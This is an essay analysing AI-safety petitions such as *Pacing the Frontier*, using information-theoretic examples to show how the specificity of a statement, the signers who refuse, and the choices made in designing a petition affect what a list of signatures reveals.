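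We also can't tell from these totals what share of people agreed with each statement. The 134,015 signers of the superintelligence statement are fewer than one in 40,000 of the world's adults, but most adults have never heard of it, so they haven't refused to sign. The same is true of AI employees who were never invited to sign *Pacing the Frontier*.

### The same thousand people, two texts

To see what specificity does on its own, suppose an organizer can send either of two texts to the same 1,000 researchers, of whom 500 think AI is seriously dangerous (believers) and 500 don't (doubters). The first text is a vague statement that the danger deserves attention. 80% of the believers and 40% of the doubters would sign it, so it would get 600 names, and believers would be twice as likely as doubters to sign (a likelihood ratio of 2). The second is a specific demand that the researchers' own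 employers stop training larger models. 20% of the believers and 1% of the doubters would sign it, so it would get 105 names, with a likelihood ratio of 20.

We can measure how much an observer learns from each text in bits. One bit is the information it takes to settle a question with two equally likely answers, such as whether a fair coin landed heads or tails. An observer who thinks there is a 50% chance that a researcher is a believer is missing one bit. If the observer's estimate is p, then:

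missing information = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

At 67% the observer is still missing 0.92 bits, so a signature that raises the estimate from 50% to 67% supplies only 0.08 bits. At 95% the observer is missing 0.28 bits, so a signature that raises the estimate that far supplies 0.72. These are the results for both texts:

| | Vague text | Specific text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of signers | 600 | 105 |
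| Chance that a signer is a believer | 67% | 95% |
| Information from a signature | 0.08 bits | 0.72 bits |
| Chance that someone who refuses is a believer | 25% | 45% |
| Information from a refusal | 0.19 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Average information per person asked | 0.125 bits | 0.083 bits |

If the observer knows whom the organizer asked, the vague text is more informative on average, because refusals are also evidence. Only 100 of the 400 people who refuse the vague text are believers. Refusing the specific text reveals almost nothing, since most believers refuse it too.

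Usually, though, readers see only the signers' names. In that case, each signature on the specific text gives them about nine times as much information as one on the vague text. The specific text's list also gives more information in total, with its 105 names supplying about 76 bits about who is a believer, compared with about 49 bits from the 600 names on the vague text.

The specific text can also be more informative than the vague one for an observer who knows about the refusals. If 1% of doubters sign the specific text, it becomes more informative once about 27% of believers sign it. An organizer could therefore lose two thirds of the believers who would have signed the vague text and still convey as much information. But this holds only if almost all doubters refuse to sign. If 5% of them sign, the share of believers needed rises to about 37%.

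### The argument over *Pacing the Frontier*

Mowshowitz places *Pacing the Frontier* on the "Pareto frontier", meaning that any stronger wording would have lost signers. He gives much of the credit to three choices. The statement calls for preparation and leaves open whether anyone should slow down now. It uses the word "pace" where earlier texts had "pause" or "slowdown". It doesn't spell out how bad the worst outcomes could be. So people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down, or disagreed with other signers about the danger.

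Soares calls the result "softpedaling". He objects to the phrase "address emerging risks", which he suspects is meant to make readers think of models that break out of a test and hack another company, and signers think of machines that could replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but says this was the right choice.

Soares and Mowshowitz disagree about other phrases too. Soares objects to "To realize AI's potential" because he thinks AI's potential to wipe us out is much easier to realize than its potential to cure aging. Mowshowitz finds this too harsh, though he would have preferred "potential upside". Soares also thinks security measures would be useless against superintelligent machines that can improve themselves. Mowshowitz replies that the measures are necessary even if not sufficient, and that it is easier to get people to agree on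 the necessary steps first. To Soares, the statement's mention of work already underway to monitor new models looks like a pretense that the companies have things under control. Mowshowitz sees it as a way to appeal to the White House by building on existing policy.

However, they agree on a lot. Soares is glad the statement exists and praises its clear request and its openness about automated AI research. The main question between them is how many people would have refused to sign something stronger, and nobody has measured that. Some signers clearly would have accepted more, such as Leo Gao, who wants the world to slow down. Others might have dropped out. For example, viemccoy wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping" in the same post that praised the statement.

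The example with 1,000 researchers gives Soares some support, because a much shorter list could have better shown outsiders how worried AI employees are. But the organizers of these statements usually have other aims too. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute both say they wanted to create common knowledge, which exists when people know that many others share a concern and know that those others know it too. A long list helps because an employee who felt alone can see hundreds of colleagues on it. One reader of Mowshowitz's post, who sometimes talks to policymakers, commented that public statements like this give them "cover" to act. A nervous official probably gets more cover from 1,300 names than from 200, even if the 200 mean it more.

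Some of the vagueness may also have come from the companies. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Soares had guessed that everyone's communications teams fought hard over the wording. If so, the text shows what at least one company could tolerate, and its employees might have been willing to sign something stronger.

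The loose wording also made it easier for companies to support very different statements at the same time. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that the request came days after the same labs championed openness. OpenAI, for example, endorsed *Pacing the Frontier* and also signed the July 2026 letter in favor of open-weight models. These positions are compatible but hard to combine, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. If *Pacing the Frontier* had said how to treat such models, OpenAI might have had to choose which statement to support.

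Even when many people support a vague aim, they still have to argue about the means later. In September 2026, after world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence, Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

### Believers who dislike the demand

A specific demand also drives away people who share the concern but dislike the remedy. In the example, 400 of the 500 believers refuse to sign the specific text. Suppose 250 of them refuse because they think stopping would let a less careful company take the lead. They would make up 28% of the 895 people who refuse, and an observer couldn't tell them apart from people who think AI is safe.

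Company leaders disagree about remedies in this way. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), the leaders who published manifestos in the summer of 2026 each had a different theory of the danger and a different way to contain it. Hassabis wanted a federally overseen, industry-funded standards body to test models before release. Huang argued that open models give American developers and security experts more tools. If Huang refused to sign a call for strict limits on open models, we would learn very little about how dangerous he thinks AI is, because we already know he dislikes such limits.

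But a detailed proposal doesn't always divide people. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Hassabis's idea. Making the reviews voluntary at first may have helped. An added detail can even attract signers. The superintelligence statement specifies when the prohibition could end, and a researcher who fears a permanent ban might sign because of that clause.

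Specific demands can also attract people who don't fear a catastrophe, as the pause letter did. A specific demand is good evidence of a belief only if people without that belief would rarely want the same thing.

### People who would sign anything

Some people will sign almost any warning about AI. Like the committed activists in Ekmekci and Lauermann's model, they make a count of signatures harder to interpret. Lohmann's *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (1993) explains why an observer should discount their signatures. In the model, some extremists take part in a costly political action, such as a protest, regardless of their private information, because they want to push a political leader toward their preferred policy. The leader allows for the number of extremists who would have turned up anyway and considers how many moderates joined them.

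Strong demands can make a list of signatures less informative, because moderates are often the first to drop out. Suppose an organizer asks 100 campaigners, who always sign, and 900 moderates, who look at the latest evidence. If 60% of the moderates sign a mild statement when the evidence is alarming and 30% when it is reassuring, the list has either 640 or 370 names, and readers can easily tell from its length what the moderates think. If a much stronger demand attracts only 5% of the moderates when the evidence is alarming and 2% when it is reassuring, the list has either 145 or 118 names, and most of them are campaigners in both cases.

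The likelihood ratio for a moderate's signature is higher with the strong demand, at 2.5 instead of 2. But an observer who sees only the total needs to know how many campaigners there are to interpret it. If there could be anywhere from 80 to 120 of them, a list of 130 names could fit either alarming or reassuring evidence. The totals for the mild statement would still be far enough apart to distinguish the two cases.

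If observers can see who signed, they learn the most from the names of people who often refuse. Dean Ball had publicly criticized the superintelligence statement, so we know he doesn't sign every warning about AI, and that makes his name on *Pacing the Frontier* better evidence. Mowshowitz signed the superintelligence statement and has warned about AI for years. If he signs the next warning too, he will no doubt mean it, but observers will learn little from his name.

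People who think that AI could kill everyone have more reason to organize petitions than people who think it is fairly safe, so officials should expect more warnings than reassurances even if opinion is evenly divided. *Competitive Political Action* argues that a rational policymaker who hears from two sides allows for one side's stronger incentive to act, so the more active side gains no systematic advantage. The other side organizes too, though. Willison counts 235 companies on the letter in favor of open-weight models, and some of them have a lot of money at stake.

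### Could a better design help?

Organizers might be able to collect more specific information without losing so many signers. *Pacing the Frontier* did this to some extent by letting people add personal comments. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote in his comment that he would like AI labs to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Unlike the shared text, his comment asked for something from companies like his own. Nobody else had to agree with it, so it probably didn't drive away any signers.

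But only about 6% of signers left a comment, and most readers see only the few that journalists choose. Axios quoted Gao's comparison of the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, while the CNN report that ABC7 carried quoted Schulman's much calmer comment. Readers of the two reports may have formed different impressions of the same list. Organizers could avoid this by asking every signer the same short question, such as whether companies should slow down now, and publishing the totals.

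A graded statement offers several sentences of increasing strength, and people choose all those they accept. Suppose the organizer in the example puts the vague and specific texts on the same form. If everyone signs what they would have signed before, and everyone who signs the specific text also signs the vague one, then 105 people sign both, 495 sign only the vague one, and 400 sign neither. The chance that someone is a believer is 95% in the first group, 61% in the second and 25% in the third. An observer who knows about the refusals learns an average of 0.168 bits per person, more than from either text alone.

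A form like this could have settled much of the argument between Soares and Mowshowitz, because we would know how many signers accept the word "stop". But some moderates might refuse to put their names on the same page as a demand they reject, and companies might be less likely to endorse a form that shows how many of their employees want them to stop. Ticking an extra box also takes little effort, so someone who wants strict rules might tick the strongest sentence without quite believing it.

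Comments and graded statements reveal more about what signers think, but they don't oblige anyone to act. A conditional pledge could oblige signers to act. For example, a company could promise to limit its training runs if all its main rivals promise the same, so that it wouldn't have to slow down alone and fall behind.

An insincere company can also sign a conditional pledge if it expects another company to refuse. Suppose it gains one unit of praise for signing and loses 20 units if the pledge takes effect. It will sign if it thinks the pledge has less than a 5% chance of taking effect. So if the pledge requires five signatures, the first may be very weak evidence of sincerity. The fifth is much stronger evidence, because that company knows its signature will put the pledge into effect. As with other binding promises, outsiders must also be able to recognize a breach.

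Axios reports that in June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for a pause, but calling for a mechanism does not commit a lab to using it. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, warned that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues, since competitors generally may not agree to limit what they produce.

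Organizers can offer individuals a similar condition by keeping the list secret until, say, 500 people have signed. This protects the first signers from standing alone, and it might persuade some frightened employees to join. It could also make the total harder to interpret, because a long list may partly reflect a high threshold rather than great concern. *Slacktivism* (Ginzburg 2019) models government petition systems in which a petition triggers a political outcome once it reaches a quota of signatures. When there are very many citizens and signing is only a small burden, a higher quota leads more people to sign but leaves society worse off.

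The simplest improvement would be to publish how many people the organizer invited. Suppose the specific text from the example has 105 signers, and believers and doubters sign at the same rates as before. If the organizer invited 1,000 people, about half of them must be believers, and each signer is 95% likely to be one. If the organizer invited 5,000, only about 6% are believers, and each signer is 55% likely to be one. The text and the number of names are the same in both cases, but the larger group has so many doubters that the 1% who sign supply nearly half of the signatures.

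Publishing the names of everyone invited would reveal even more, but it would also put pressure on them, and some might sign a vague text just to avoid appearing on a list of those who refused. If that pressure led 95% of believers and 80% of doubters to sign, the likelihood ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.2. Organizers could avoid most of this pressure by publishing only how many people they invited from each company or profession. They could also count refusals separately from invitations that got no reply, since some people never open the email.
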